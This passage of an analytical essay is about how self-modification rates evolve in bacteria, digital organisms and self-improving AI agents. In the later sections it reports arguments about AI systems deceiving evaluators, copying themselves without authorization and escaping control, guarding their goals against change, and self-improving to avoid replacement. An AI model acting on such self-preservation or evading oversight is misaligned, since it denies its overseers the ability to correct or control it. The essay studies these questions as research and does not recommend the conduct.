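| Random change about every 30 generations | 16 |
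| Alternating about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Alternating about every 30 generations | 45,802 |

When the environment switched every 30 generations, about 1.5 per cent of nearby mutants were already suited to the state that came next. The programs had evolved towards designs that one or two mutations could convert from suiting one state to suiting the other. When the environment switched every 3 generations, the programs were poorly suited to its current state.

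The researchers then let each program inherit its own mutation rate, with small random changes. When the rate started at 0.001 mutations per copied instruction, it stayed near that value in the environment that alternated every 30 generations, ending at 0.00092, but fell to 0.0000074 in the constant environment, about 125 times lower. When it started ten times lower, it nearly doubled to 0.00019 in the alternating environment, about 12 times the final rate in the constant one. Because the two starting points led to different final rates, the populations may not have reached a stable rate even after 30,000 generations. When the environment switched every 3 generations, the rate fell to very low values, as it did in the constant environment.

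A better mix of mutations helped programs return to conditions their ancestors had met, while a higher rate helped them adapt to new ones. Kumawat and colleagues moved the evolved programs to an environment with 127 new functions to discover. Programs from the 30-generation environment, with the mutation rates they had evolved, acquired about 42 functions, compared with 30 for the ancestor and 18 for programs from the 3-generation environment. Programs that had evolved at a fixed rate did about equally well whatever their history, but the differences returned when the researchers gave them the evolved mutation rates. Random environmental change also favoured a high rate, but it gave programs no recurring target to bias their mutations towards.

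These results seem to conflict with those of Clune and colleagues, whose digital organisms evolved mutation rates far too low for long-term adaptation. Those organisms waited a long time between improvements, which favoured low rates, and this probably explains much of the difference. In the 30-generation environment, a useful mutation was never far away and soon became valuable. Even a variant that stopped mutating would have needed about 100 generations to grow from one program to half the population. By then the environment would have switched three times, and each switch would have left the variant's descendants with the wrong functions.

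Alternation alone is not enough, because Clune and colleagues also tried periodic changes in their complex environment and the rates still ended too low. The two studies also judge the rate by different standards. Clune and colleagues compared it with the rate that produced the highest final fitness. Kumawat and colleagues compared it with the rate that produced the most mutants suited to the opposite state, which they estimated to be about twice the evolved rate. The experiment by Kumawat and colleagues shows that a well-timed cycle can stop the mutation rate from collapsing, but it doesn't show whether selection can find the best rate for long-term improvement.

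### Paying for better mutations

Selection can favour a better mix of mutations even when the environment never changes. The theory in *Evolution of evolvability in rapidly adapting populations* shows how this happens when many linked beneficial mutations compete. Ferrare and Good consider a variant that changes which mutations its carriers can acquire, how often they acquire them, or how much those mutations help. Let w(x) be the chance that the variant takes over if it first appears in a cell whose fitness is x above the population's average. Their central formula is approximately

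x·w(x) + ∫ μ(s)·[w(x + s) − w(x)] ds − v·w′(x) − ½·w(x)² = 0

The first term is the growth of the variant's lineage, which is faster when its first cell is fitter. In the second, μ(s) is the rate at which carriers acquire mutations with benefit s. Each such mutation moves the lineage from x to x + s, and the integral adds up the resulting gains in its chance of success. The third term accounts for the rest of the population, whose average fitness rises by v per generation and erodes the lineage's lead. Here w′(x) is how quickly the chance of success changes with that lead. The last term accounts for the risk that the lineage dies out through bad luck while it is small. The variant's overall chance of success is the average of w(x + s_m) over all the cells in which it might first appear, where s_m is the variant's own immediate effect on fitness, which can be negative.

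Ferrare and Good's simplified solutions can be applied to a population of 100 million cells in which ordinary beneficial mutations raise fitness by 1 per cent and occur at a rate of 0.00001 per cell per generation. A variant that makes beneficial mutations ten times as frequent is then about 1,000 times as likely to take over as a neutral variant. One that doubles their benefit is about 2,400 times as likely. Selection would favour this second variant even if it immediately lowered fitness by 2 per cent. If beneficial mutations spread one at a time, that loss would cancel the 2 per cent gain from an improved mutation. When they compete, however, the variant can start in one of the fittest cells and gain from several improved mutations in succession.

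A few especially good mutations can matter more than the total number. In the same population, adding a few possible mutations with a 2 per cent benefit helps a variant about 1,000 times as much as adding equally frequent ones with a 1 per cent benefit. A lineage could therefore succeed because of a change in which mutations it can produce, even if its overall mutation rate barely changes.

Two *E. coli* strains from Lenski's experiment illustrate the trade-off. One was initially about 4.4 per cent less fit than the other. When researchers repeatedly reran both strains' evolution from that point, the weaker strain adapted faster and was on average 1.4 per cent fitter after about 900 generations. An account from the BEACON Center, which studies evolution, attributes the weaker strain's eventual win partly to a starvation-response gene, because mutations in that gene could still benefit it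 more than its rival.

The same theory predicts that selection will often do the opposite, favouring an immediate benefit at the expense of future improvement. In the population of 100 million, a variant that prevents all further improvement is still favoured if its immediate benefit exceeds about 1.2 per cent, which is hardly more than one ordinary beneficial mutation provides. Its lineage can take over before its rivals acquire the further mutations they would need to beat it. By analogy, an edit that raises an agent's score now but makes its code harder to improve could spread through a self-improvement loop.

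The theory assumes tight linkage and a constant environment. It does not cover benefits that appear only when conditions change, so it cannot by itself explain the mutable gene in *Pseudomonas* or the effect of the 30-generation cycle.

### How much depends on the environments

Kumawat and colleagues varied the speed of alternation but used only one pair of alternating states. In *The variability of evolvability*, Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) compared 105 pairs of environments, always switching every 300 generations. Their simulated organisms were rows of cells controlled by a network of genes, and an organism's fitness depended on how closely the pattern its cells developed matched the environment's target. The targets for each pair of environments followed the same rule from different starting conditions.

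The outcome differed greatly from pair to pair. In two of 15 pairs the researchers examined closely, a growing share of offspring were fitter than their parents just after each switch, as the theory of targeted change predicts. In two other pairs, the organisms evolved networks that could produce either pattern, depending on the starting condition. They no longer needed a mutation to switch, and the share of fitter offspring fell. In many experiments, evolvability did not increase by the measures used.

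The second outcome may matter for software. An agent that reads its task and adjusts its behaviour during a run can cope with recurring changes without altering its inherited files. Selection would then do little to favour parts that are easy to edit.

Alternating between targets could also do harm. With one pair of targets, adapting to the first left the population on a wide plateau under the second, where most mutations had no effect and progress was harder than from a random start. With another pair, it left the population where many mutations brought an improvement. Petak and colleagues could not predict the outcome from the targets' overlap or difficulty. The only useful predictor they found was how much the best organism's mutants differed in fitness under the next target.

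Organisms from alternating environments were consistently more robust, meaning that a random mutation changed their pattern less on average. Stability in most of the system therefore evolved more reliably than useful change in particular places. A shorter interval might have produced more targeted change, since Kumawat and colleagues also found a much weaker effect at 300 generations than at 30. But a generation in one model may not correspond to a generation in the other.

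Other simulations also indicate that environmental change has to follow some order. Steiner (2012), in *Environmental Noise, Genetic Diversity and the Evolution of Evolvability and Robustness*, found that evolvability emerged more readily when each environment tended to resemble the one before it than when conditions were stable or varied at random. Draghi and Wagner (2008) found that evolvability could evolve with or without recombination. In their model, non-random environmental change could also favour modular variation, in which mutations tend to alter some groups of traits without disturbing others.

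## The case that designed change differs from mutation

The theories described so far treat mutations as accidents that arise whether or not they would help. A language model that edits an agent proposes changes meant to fix known failures, and it can rewrite a whole component in one step. The loop tests the new version before any descendant inherits it, and people choose the test and pay for the computing time. A critic could reasonably conclude that we can learn little about software like this from bacteria.

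Most of these differences change the numbers in the biological theory more than its logic. For example, edits are made for reasons, so more of them may be beneficial. In Wylie and colleagues' theory, selection favours a mutator once the beneficial share of its mutations exceeds 1/(1 + Ns). For a loop with 100 agents (N) and improvements worth 10 per cent (s), that threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Random changes to working code would hardly ever reach it, but a capable language model's edits might, so design could help a mutator spread.

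Testing has a similar effect. In Good and Desai's theory, the mutation rate settles where a lineage inherits an average of one harmful mutation in the time it takes for the next improvement to arrive. If a test rejects 95 per cent of harmful edits, descendants inherit a twentieth of them, and the lineage can make 20 times as many edits before selection favours a lower rate. Some harmful edits still pass because their faults show up only on tasks that the test leaves out.

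Large edits make hitchhiking harder. In Ara−2, the damaged repair gene stayed in place for about 40,000 generations while it caused mutations elsewhere. An agent that makes large edits to itself, by contrast, may overwrite the instruction that called for them. If each edit has a one-in-five chance of doing so, only 11 per cent of lineages still carry the instruction after ten edits, which leaves it little time to spread.

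### Programs on a one-way tree

Harris rebuilds the theory for designed change. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, but designed changes need not be. Harris therefore models every possible program as a point on an endless branching tree, in which a lineage never returns to an earlier design. The chance that a parent produces each possible child depends on the parent's code. People cannot adjust this chance, but they do control fitness, which is the computing power they give to a program's descendants.

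Nothing in this set-up makes fitness rise. If each program has only one child, every child could be worse than its parent, and the lineage could decline forever.

A lineage's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, which is found by taking the s-th root of the total number of descendants one program has after s generations. As s grows, this root usually settles on the factor by which the lineage multiplies in a typical generation. A lineage that alternately doubles and halves has an exponent of 1, because it returns to its original size every two generations. When two lineages compete, the one with the higher exponent approaches 100 per cent of the population.

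A program's exponent is at least as high as any descendant's, because everything a descendant produces also counts towards the ancestor's total. A program that makes mostly useless children can therefore have a high exponent if one line of its descendants does very well.

Harris then adds a condition under which average fitness must rise to the highest value any program on the tree can reach or approach. Every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies.

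Suppose, for example, that the highest reachable fitness is 2 and η is 10 per cent. Locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 multiply, as a group, by more than 1.9 per generation. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less grow more slowly. So do unlocked programs with a fitness above 1.9, because a tenth of their offspring are locked copies that join the first group, so the unlocked programs multiply by at most 90 per cent of 2, or 1.8. The locked group therefore takes over, and the same argument works for 1.99 or any other threshold below 2.

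The proof also implies that self-edits become ever rarer across the population, because the share of locked programs tends to 100 per cent. This agrees with the reduction principle, although Harris's model does not assume that most changes do harm. But part of the conclusion follows directly from the definition of a locked copy, which can never start editing again, even if a good improvement becomes available.

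In one of Harris's examples of this decline, successive versions have fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which approach 1 but never reach it. If half of each version's offspring are locked copies of it and the other half are the next version, the most common program after 100 generations is a locked copy of the 11th version. After 10,000 generations it is a copy of about the 119th, so a hundred times as many generations bring only about 12 times as many edits. Yet each group of locked copies eventually gives way to copies of a later version. The programs that do well at any late date therefore descend from a long line of constantly edited versions, even though almost no editing occurs in the living population.

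The result requires a limit on fitness. If new versions keep improving fast enough, the newest unlocked program can repeatedly outgrow the locked copies of older ones, and the locked share may stay near η. Whether edits die out therefore depends on whether large improvements run out, as it did in Ara−1. A loop that allocates computing power by the score on a fixed benchmark has a limit, because no score can exceed 100 per cent, but sales or influence may have no comparable limit.

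Programs in Harris's tree also cannot merge their code (recombination) or change how they design successors in response to the rest of the population. Real loops keep an archive of old versions, so an agent that edits itself every time never loses its earlier design. This removes much of the advantage that faithful copying has in the model.

### When a faithful copier beats a better program

Suppose a program has a fitness of 1.2 but copies itself exactly only 90 per cent of the time. The rest of its offspring do not work and leave no descendants, so its lineage multiplies by 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08, per generation. A rival with a fitness of 1.1 that always copies itself exactly multiplies by 1.1. If the two start in equal numbers, the rival outnumbers the fitter program by more than six to one after 100 generations.

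Small changes to the example reverse the result. In the table, 90 per cent of copies are still exact, but what happens to the other 10 per cent varies.

| What happens to the tenth that are not exact copies | Long-run growth per generation | Result against the perfect copier (1.10) |
|---|---|---|
| All are dead | 1.08 | Loses |
| One in six works as well as the parent | 1.10 | Ties |
| Half work as well as the parent | 1.14 | Wins |
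| One in 100 has a fitness of 1.3, and the rest are dead | 1.17 | Wins eventually |
| The loop replaces each dead one, at 5 per cent of the cost of running a child | 1.19 | Wins |

In the fourth row, the improved program also copies itself intact 90 per cent of the time, so its lineage multiplies by 1.3 × 0.9. Any fitness above about 1.222 would be enough, and that threshold is less than 2 per cent higher than the original 1.2. This holds however rarely the improvement occurs, because an ancestor's exponent is at least as high as its best descendant's.

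The rarity of the improvement affects only how long the reversal takes. In the table, 1 in 1,000 of all offspring has the improvement. The editing lineage first shrinks from half the population to about 39 per cent, then is back to half after about 64 generations. If only one in a million offspring has the improvement, the lineage shrinks to about 12 per cent and takes about 181 generations to return to half.

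Those times assume an enormous population. Among 100 agents, half of them from the editing lineage, a one-in-a-million improvement would take about 20,000 generations to appear, by which time the lineage would have died out. Clune and colleagues' non-mutating programs beat rivals with better long-run prospects in much the same way. Lineage exponents show which lineage would win if it survived long enough, but self-improvement loops usually have small populations.

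The last row of the table may be the closest to a real self-improvement loop. If a test finds the dead offspring early, the program loses only the resources needed for another attempt. For the copier to win, each failed attempt would have to use more than about 80 per cent of the resources needed to run a child. The answer then depends on the resources used in testing, which have no close equivalent in bacteria.

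The table's second and third rows show that a lineage can also succeed by becoming harder to break. Biologists call a related effect the survival of the flattest, and Harris cites virus experiments that confirmed it. In Harris's formula, a population on a wide fitness peak can outgrow one on a taller, narrower peak. With ten traits and mutations whose typical size is a tenth of the narrower peak's width, a population on a peak of height 2.4 multiplies by about 1.46 per generation, while one on a peak of height 2.0 that is twice as wide multiplies by about 1.56. For software, this effect might favour agents whose code still works after most edits, and those agents could then edit themselves more with less risk of breaking.

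### Search effort as a decision

Harris's programs cannot decide how much to search. Lo and Zhao model that decision and compare it with two simpler ways of adapting. Each individual picks one of two actions, and in each generation the environment determines which action produces offspring. A lineage grows fastest when the share of its members picking an action equals the chance that the action succeeds. One action's chance of success then rises permanently from 40 to 60 per cent, at a point when only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that is now best.

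Under Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviour stays fixed, and the population adapts as well-adapted individuals outgrow the rest. Under Lamarckian evolution, offspring also inherit what their parents learned. Poorly adapted individuals close a tenth of their remaining gap in each generation and pass on the improvement. Under agent-directed evolution, an agent also generates variants of itself and keeps the best before learning from it. Lo and Zhao measured how many generations each process took to remove 99 per cent of the loss in growth caused by poor adaptation. The Darwinian population needed about 145, the Lamarckian one 22, and the agent-directed one 6.2 with a single variant per generation.

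The ranking depends on how well individuals learn. If they close only 1 per cent of the gap per generation, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations and is slower than the Darwinian one. The Darwinian figure also comes from a population without mutation, which would never adapt if nobody had the right behaviour at the start.

Learning also weakens selection. As the poorly adapted lineage improves, its growth rate approaches its rival's, and the shares of the two lineages almost stop changing. An inherited tendency to edit more can hitchhike only if its lineage outgrows the others by a wide margin, so it has little chance to spread this way when all agents quickly learn the same improvements.

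The benefit of trying more variants has a simple form in the easiest case, where a single variant might close nearly the whole gap. Lo and Zhao measure the benefit by the average fall in the natural logarithm of the gap. With n variants, it is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

The gap that remains after one variant is a random fraction between 0 and 1. The logarithm of that fraction, without its minus sign, has the same distribution as the lifetime of a light bulb that lasts one year on average and is equally likely to fail at any moment, however old it is. The best of n variants corresponds to the last of n bulbs to fail. On average, the first bulb fails after 1/n of a year, the next after a further 1/(n − 1), and so on, with the last failing a full year after the one before it.

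One variant gives a benefit of 1, ten give 2.93 and 100 give 5.19. In this easiest case the benefit has no upper limit, but each extra variant adds less than the one before. On harder problems the benefit is limited. For example, if no variant can close more than half the gap, the benefit cannot exceed 0.69, however many variants there are.

The best number of variants depends on what the agent wants and what trials cost. If it only wants to adapt in as few generations as possible and can run its trials in parallel, it should try as many as it can. Lo and Zhao's example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, where roughly 10,000 agents ran at once and found the solution in about 88 hours. If an agent instead wants to reach a target cheaply, it should make this ratio as small as possible:

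(1 + c × n) / (speed of adaptation with n variants)

Here c is the resources one trial uses as a fraction of the fixed amount each generation uses. When c is 0.05 and learning closes a tenth of the gap, the best number of trials is nine if a single variant could close the whole gap, five if it could close at most half, and three if it could close at most a fifth. On the hardest problems, the agent should not search at all. If it must run its trials one after another, the number that uses the fewest resources also takes the least time, because each extra trial lengthens the generation.

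Reducing the resources needed for search increases search effort much more than it changes the version the agent keeps. In the easiest case, cutting c from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the best number of variants from nine to 54. On average, the best of nine closes 90 per cent of the gap and the best of 54 about 98 per cent, so six times as many trials make the surviving edit less than a tenth larger.

The edits an agent keeps also shrink over time, even when its search effort stays the same. If the agent tries ten variants per generation, and each can close at most half the gap, then the remaining gap and the size of the next change both fall by about half each generation. Ten generations later, the average change is less than a thousandth of the first. Researchers who tracked only the differences between successive versions would see almost no change, even though the agent was using as much computation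 as before.

The number n is a choice and does not behave like a mutation rate. Lo and Zhao hold it fixed across generations, along with the reach of a variant and the effectiveness of learning. Lineages with different values of n never compete, so a tendency to search more cannot hitchhike. The model also leaves out mutation and its load. It shows what a cost-conscious agent should do when its evaluator has the right target, but not what selection would produce. If a loop rewarded scores and ignored computing costs, a heritable instruction to run more trials could spread with little to stop it. If the loop made agents bear the cost of their trials, selection would probably favour something closer to the best n.

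### Bred by people or selected by an open environment

Harris and many loop designers assume that people decide which versions get computing power. In 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a debate about how long that will remain true. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels opened it in April with a warning about "evolvable AI". In their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

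Their best argument is that breeding AI may weaken developers' control over it. Farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which had no effect on the farmers' ability to control reproduction. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people or escape. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds that any imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever gets around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

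The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay he later condensed into a PNAS commentary, that present AI is thoroughly domesticated. Müller and his co-authors had pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards open evolution, but people chose the coding benchmarks that determine which of its agents reproduce, and none of the agents reproduces on its own. Boudry also denies that AI systems will want to escape as they become more capable. Chess programs, for example, have far surpassed the best human players and are no harder to control than before.

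This reply rests on a broader claim that Boudry developed with the philosopher Simon Friederich. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, they argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents. Both sides agree that losing control altogether would be dangerous. In their paper *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich warn that superintelligent AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger to human societies.

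Much of the disagreement concerns cases between the two extremes. When anyone can download and modify a model, firms may select it for obedience while users select it for engagement and attackers for offensive ability. Müller and his co-authors consider this closer to ecology than to husbandry. Boudry compares it to medieval crops and dog breeds, which thousands of people shaped without a central plan. But his own criterion for domestication, human control over reproduction, makes it a matter of degree. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* counts house cats as only partly domesticated, since many roam unsupervised. Rana and Singh, in a letter to the same journal, want measurable thresholds in place of the two labels. They would check, among other things, whether a system can start new copies of itself and whether it has access to browsers, cloud computers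 or other outside resources.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding can go wrong even while people remain in charge. Breeders of complex AI can test only its behavior, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in computers. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but say the ability opens a route from the breeder's setting to the open one. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders worked for millennia without understanding genetics, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

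Boudry is right about the Darwin Gödel Machine, but domestication does not determine how the rate of self-change evolves. Breeders act on what they can see, and other traits change as a side effect. Darwin called this unconscious selection. According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance*, he thought natural selection would inevitably operate in environments that people create, too. Lenski's group controlled the food, flasks and transfers in its long-term experiment, yet six populations became mutators without the group selecting for it. An engineer who picks agents by score could likewise favour heavy editing without intending to.

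Harris's model also suggests that people may control which programs reproduce and still get a trait they did not want. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness independently of its real ability, then under the locking condition selection raises both deception and real ability to their highest reachable values.

Engineers who breed AI systems have options that don't exist for bacteria evolving on their own in a flask. They can put the editing instructions outside the inherited files, limit how much a version may alter, or choose parents by how well their descendants perform. Barnett and colleagues did something like the last of these when they replaced failed bacterial lineages with copies of surviving ones, and a highly mutable site evolved as a result. If AI remains domesticated, the rate of self-change should therefore depend on the rules that engineers write, and it could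 rise in one loop and fall in another built on the same language model.

In an open environment, a program's fitness would be its success at surviving and copying itself. Software can be copied exactly with very little computation, so the reduction principle and Harris's locked copies both suggest that a program spreading through undefended computers would change very little. Attempts to remove it would favor more change. When the mutator bacteria had to survive three antibiotics in turn, every survivor sampled had evolved an even higher mutation rate. Boudry expects a similar arms race between escaped AI and its pursuers, and notes that some computer viruses already alter their own code to evade antivirus software. Programmers built in that ability, so these viruses aren't evidence that selection would produce it, but they do show that change can help a program survive when defenders search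 for a known pattern. By analogy with the surface genes of bacteria, the parts that defenders' tools recognize would probably change fastest, while the copying code stayed the same.

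## Whether an agent would choose to limit its own change

An agent that plans might predict what a self-edit would do to later versions of itself, whereas a bacterium with a damaged repair gene cannot foresee the harmful mutations its descendants will carry. The agent might therefore refuse an edit even if selection would reward it. Its choice should depend on whether the edit changes its goals or only the methods it uses to pursue them. A faster search routine, for example, would affect only how well it pursues its goals. Here, having a goal means only that the agent's behaviour reliably steers towards some outcome.

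### Better methods, same goals

The standard argument that an agent would seek to change its methods but resist changes to its goals comes from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). His short version, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses the example of a chess-playing robot.

1. The robot takes whatever actions it predicts will do most for its goal, which is winning chess games. It makes no difference how engineers built it.
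2. Those actions include changing its own software and hardware. A better algorithm would improve every later game, so the robot has a strong reason to look for one.
3. An edit that subtly altered the goal would last just as long. By the robot's present goal, later versions would play badly, or play something else, forever.
4. Later versions will edit themselves too, and could damage a goal that exists only implicitly in the code. The robot therefore has reason to write its goal down explicitly and guard it.

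If this is right, an agent would change its methods often and its goals almost never. Bacteria with highly mutable surface genes and stable copying genes show the same pattern, but theirs comes from selection rather than foresight. Omohundro notes that evolution and markets act only on weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting, whereas an agent examining its own code could remove weaknesses nobody has found yet. The agent would also deliberate a lot before each edit, so it could put much effort into searching for changes while making them infrequently.

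Omohundro allows some exceptions. An agent might delete part of its goal to save storage, or adopt a desire for revenge and show it to rivals to deter them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a system facing destruction may accept altered goals that keep some of its original ones.

Steps 2 and 3 conflict when one edit might both improve the agent's methods and damage its goal. Suppose each edit permanently raises performance by 1 per cent, but has a 0.5 per cent chance of ruining the goal, after which the agent achieves nothing by its original standard. Each edit is still worth making on average, because 1.01 × 0.995 is slightly more than 1. After 1,000 edits, the average achievement is about 140 times the original, but the chance that the goal has survived is only 0.7 per cent. An agent with limited room to improve, such as a robot that already wins most of its games,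 should stop editing itself far sooner.

### Waiting for a proof

Small risks add up when each edit brings a new chance of failure. A mathematical proof that an edit is beneficial avoids this, because if its axioms are true, it is as reliable for the thousandth edit as for the first. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that changes itself only when it has found such a proof.

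The program starts with one part working on the task while another generates possible rewrites of the program and searches for a proof that making a given rewrite now would bring more expected reward than leaving the program as it is. The proofs start from stored axioms that describe the hardware, the resources computation uses, the environment, the goal and the program's initial code. When the search finds a proof, the program makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

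If the machine leaves its program as it is, it keeps searching for other rewrites, so a valid proof shows that making this rewrite is better than waiting for another one. The proof must also account for any further rewrites that this one makes possible. The machine may change its goal only if it can prove that the new goal is better by the standard of the old one.

A Gödel machine controls several aspects of its own rate of change. It can spend more or less time searching for proofs if it proves that it should. If the best policy is to repeat one simple action forever, it may delete its proof searcher and never edit itself again, like one of Harris's locked copies. Schmidhuber expects the benefit of a limited rewrite to be easier to prove than that of a total one, which should keep most edits small. How often the machine edits itself depends partly on which theorem it has to prove. In one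 variant, it only has to prove that a rewrite will not make things worse, so it also makes edits that bring no benefit.

A Gödel machine cannot make an improvement, however good, unless it can prove that the change is worthwhile, and such proofs are rarely available. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some provable statements have proofs that take too long to find. For present agents, the bigger problem is probably a lack of suitable axioms. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the time spent editing it. But to prove that a new prompt will help a language model write better code, the machine would need axioms about how billions of weights respond to tasks that nobody has described yet, and a faster theorem prover would not supply them.

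The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the Gödel machine's name but replaces proofs with tests. Schmidhuber and colleagues had earlier used a method between the two, the success-story algorithm, which undoes a self-change unless the learner has earned reward faster since making it. Whether an edit survives therefore depends partly on the later edits it led to. But any test can miss a rare failure, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) warns that statistical testing is unsuitable for edits that might alter how an agent represents its goals.

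### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

A more capable successor is worth building because it will find actions that its builder could not. The builder therefore cannot check those actions one by one in advance and has to trust the successor's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that an agent relying on proofs has trouble trusting even a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

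Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved from its axioms that an action is safe, and it plans a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. Since they share the same axioms, this means proving that its own proofs are always right.

An agent cannot prove in general that a successor reasoning in the same formal system will reach only true conclusions. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true", it can already prove the statement itself. The agent can therefore vouch for a successor's conclusion only if it can reach that conclusion on its own, which defeats the purpose of building the successor.

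The agent can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but only for a limited number of generations. Imagine ten levels of agent, each with an extra axiom stating that the level below reasons reliably. An agent at level ten can approve one at level nine, which can approve one at level eight, until the lineage reaches an agent that can approve no successor of this kind. For such a lineage, the obstacle limits how often edits happen less than it limits how much of the system they can change. The agent could still replace a sorting routine whose results it can check directly, but not the part of itself that judges whether edits are safe.

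Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle in some simple settings. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should approve its successors, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that the model was very far from how a realistic AI would work. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) draw on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The obstacle is therefore serious for an agent that demands certainty, but it need not stop one that accepts good evidence short of proof.

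Demski and colleagues also sketch proofs that certain agents have no reason to modify themselves. In the simplest proof, an agent chooses its response to every possible situation at once, and only its outward behaviour affects the results. For any plan that includes self-modification, some plan without it produces the same behaviour, so self-modification cannot improve the results. But this agent can work out the best plan and has no methods left to improve, whereas real agents modify themselves because they cannot work one out.

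An agent that chooses one action at a time may have reason to change how it decides, even if its goal stays the same. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, without remembering its first choice the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If the agent expects its other choice to be red, it presses red and gets $5. If it edited itself to choose both actions together, it would press green twice and get $10.

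### Salib's case for restraint

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib accepts that self-improvement would be useful to an AI, but argues that most AIs capable of it would have good reason to refuse. He argues that the reasons people have to fear a more capable AI also apply to an AI considering whether to create a more capable successor. The successor may have different goals, almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire resources, and nobody knows how to make sure that it shares its creator's goals.

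An AI, unlike a person, could give its successor an exact copy of the function that rewarded it in training, but Salib gives two reasons why the two might still conflict. First, if the function rewards an AI only for the paper clips it makes itself, a successor trained on the copy becomes a competitor. Second, even if both AIs are trained on one shared function, they may not learn to value what it measures. An AI rewarded for making paper clips by bending metal might come to value bending. A successor trained on the same rewards might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting, which the first AI would regard as a waste of metal.

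Real systems do learn the wrong goal in this way. Salib describes an AI that received rewards for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. To pass on its learned goals, an AI would first have to find them among billions of parameters, which people cannot yet do either.

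Whether an AI holds back depends on when it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and giving a successor its own goals. It has reason to hold back only while it has the first two and lacks the third, which happens in the two of the six possible orders where the ability to pass on goals comes last. Salib considers one of these the most likely, with recognising the risk first and self-improvement second, because each later ability seems to require most of what the one before it requires. He predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human-level ability, at least if the AIs get to decide.

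Gans (2018) examined the same question earlier, in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, using formal economic models. According to Salib, those models assume that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower systems specialised in gaining power, and that it cannot make their goals match its own. Salib's argument depends on neither assumption, but it does depend on the AI having goals of its own and caring what happens to them after an edit.

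### Replies to Salib

One reply is that many improvements don't change an agent's goals. An agent can use faster processors, add a calculator or correct a bug without retraining the network that determines what it pursues. Salib concedes that better hardware is fairly low-risk, but thinks a large enough increase in speed could still change an agent's priorities. Copies of an agent could also become rivals if each copy's goal refers only to itself. These risks are reasons to be careful with some improvements, but hardly reasons to refuse all of them.

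The reply fits today's self-improvement loops well, because most of them edit the software around a language model and leave its weights unchanged, whereas Salib's argument is clearest for retraining. But an agent's standing instructions can contain both a debugging procedure and a statement of the agent's purpose, so one careless edit could change both its methods and its goals.

An agent could also test a successor before giving it any power, and restore the old version if something went wrong. Restoring the old version works only if the successor cannot prevent it, since a successor with new goals would have the same reason to protect them as the old version had to protect its own. Storing the old version in an archive outside the agent's control would remove that difficulty, although the tests could still miss a goal that affects behavior only in rare situations.

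Competition further weakens the case for restraint. Suppose an agent that stays as it is has a 20 per cent chance of remaining in use, because better systems are likely to replace it. If it improves itself, it has an 80 per cent chance of remaining in use and a 60 per cent chance of keeping its goals. That gives a 48 per cent chance that a system with its goals is still running, compared with 20 per cent if it doesn't change. An agent that cared only about its goals would take the risk. Omohundro similarly describes systems that accept changes to their goals when threatened.

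Salib answers that AIs could agree not to race. They might do this more easily than people can, because they could show one another their code, verify one another's intentions, and rely less on trust. However, the agreement would have to cover every capable system, including new ones as people build them, and its parties would have to detect secret self-edits.

### When cautious agents persist

If some agents limit their own change and others do not, selection acts on how fast each lineage grows, whatever the agents' reasons. As with the faithful copier and the fitter program, the cautious lineage wins only if its rival loses more growth to broken versions than it gains from successful edits. If successful edits raise growth by 6 per cent per generation, more than about 5.7 per cent of edited versions would have to break for the cautious lineage to win.

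The chance that an edit changes an agent's goals does not affect the competition between cautious and incautious lineages. Selection does not act against a version with new goals if it works and reproduces as well as before, even though the earlier version would have regarded the change as a disaster. If only 2 per cent of edited versions break, the incautious lineage grows from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 120 generations. If each member also has a 5 per cent chance per generation of changing its goals, only about 1 in 500 of the lineage will still have the original goals by then. Every cautious agent may have foreseen this and refused such edits, but that would not have stopped the incautious lineage from taking over.

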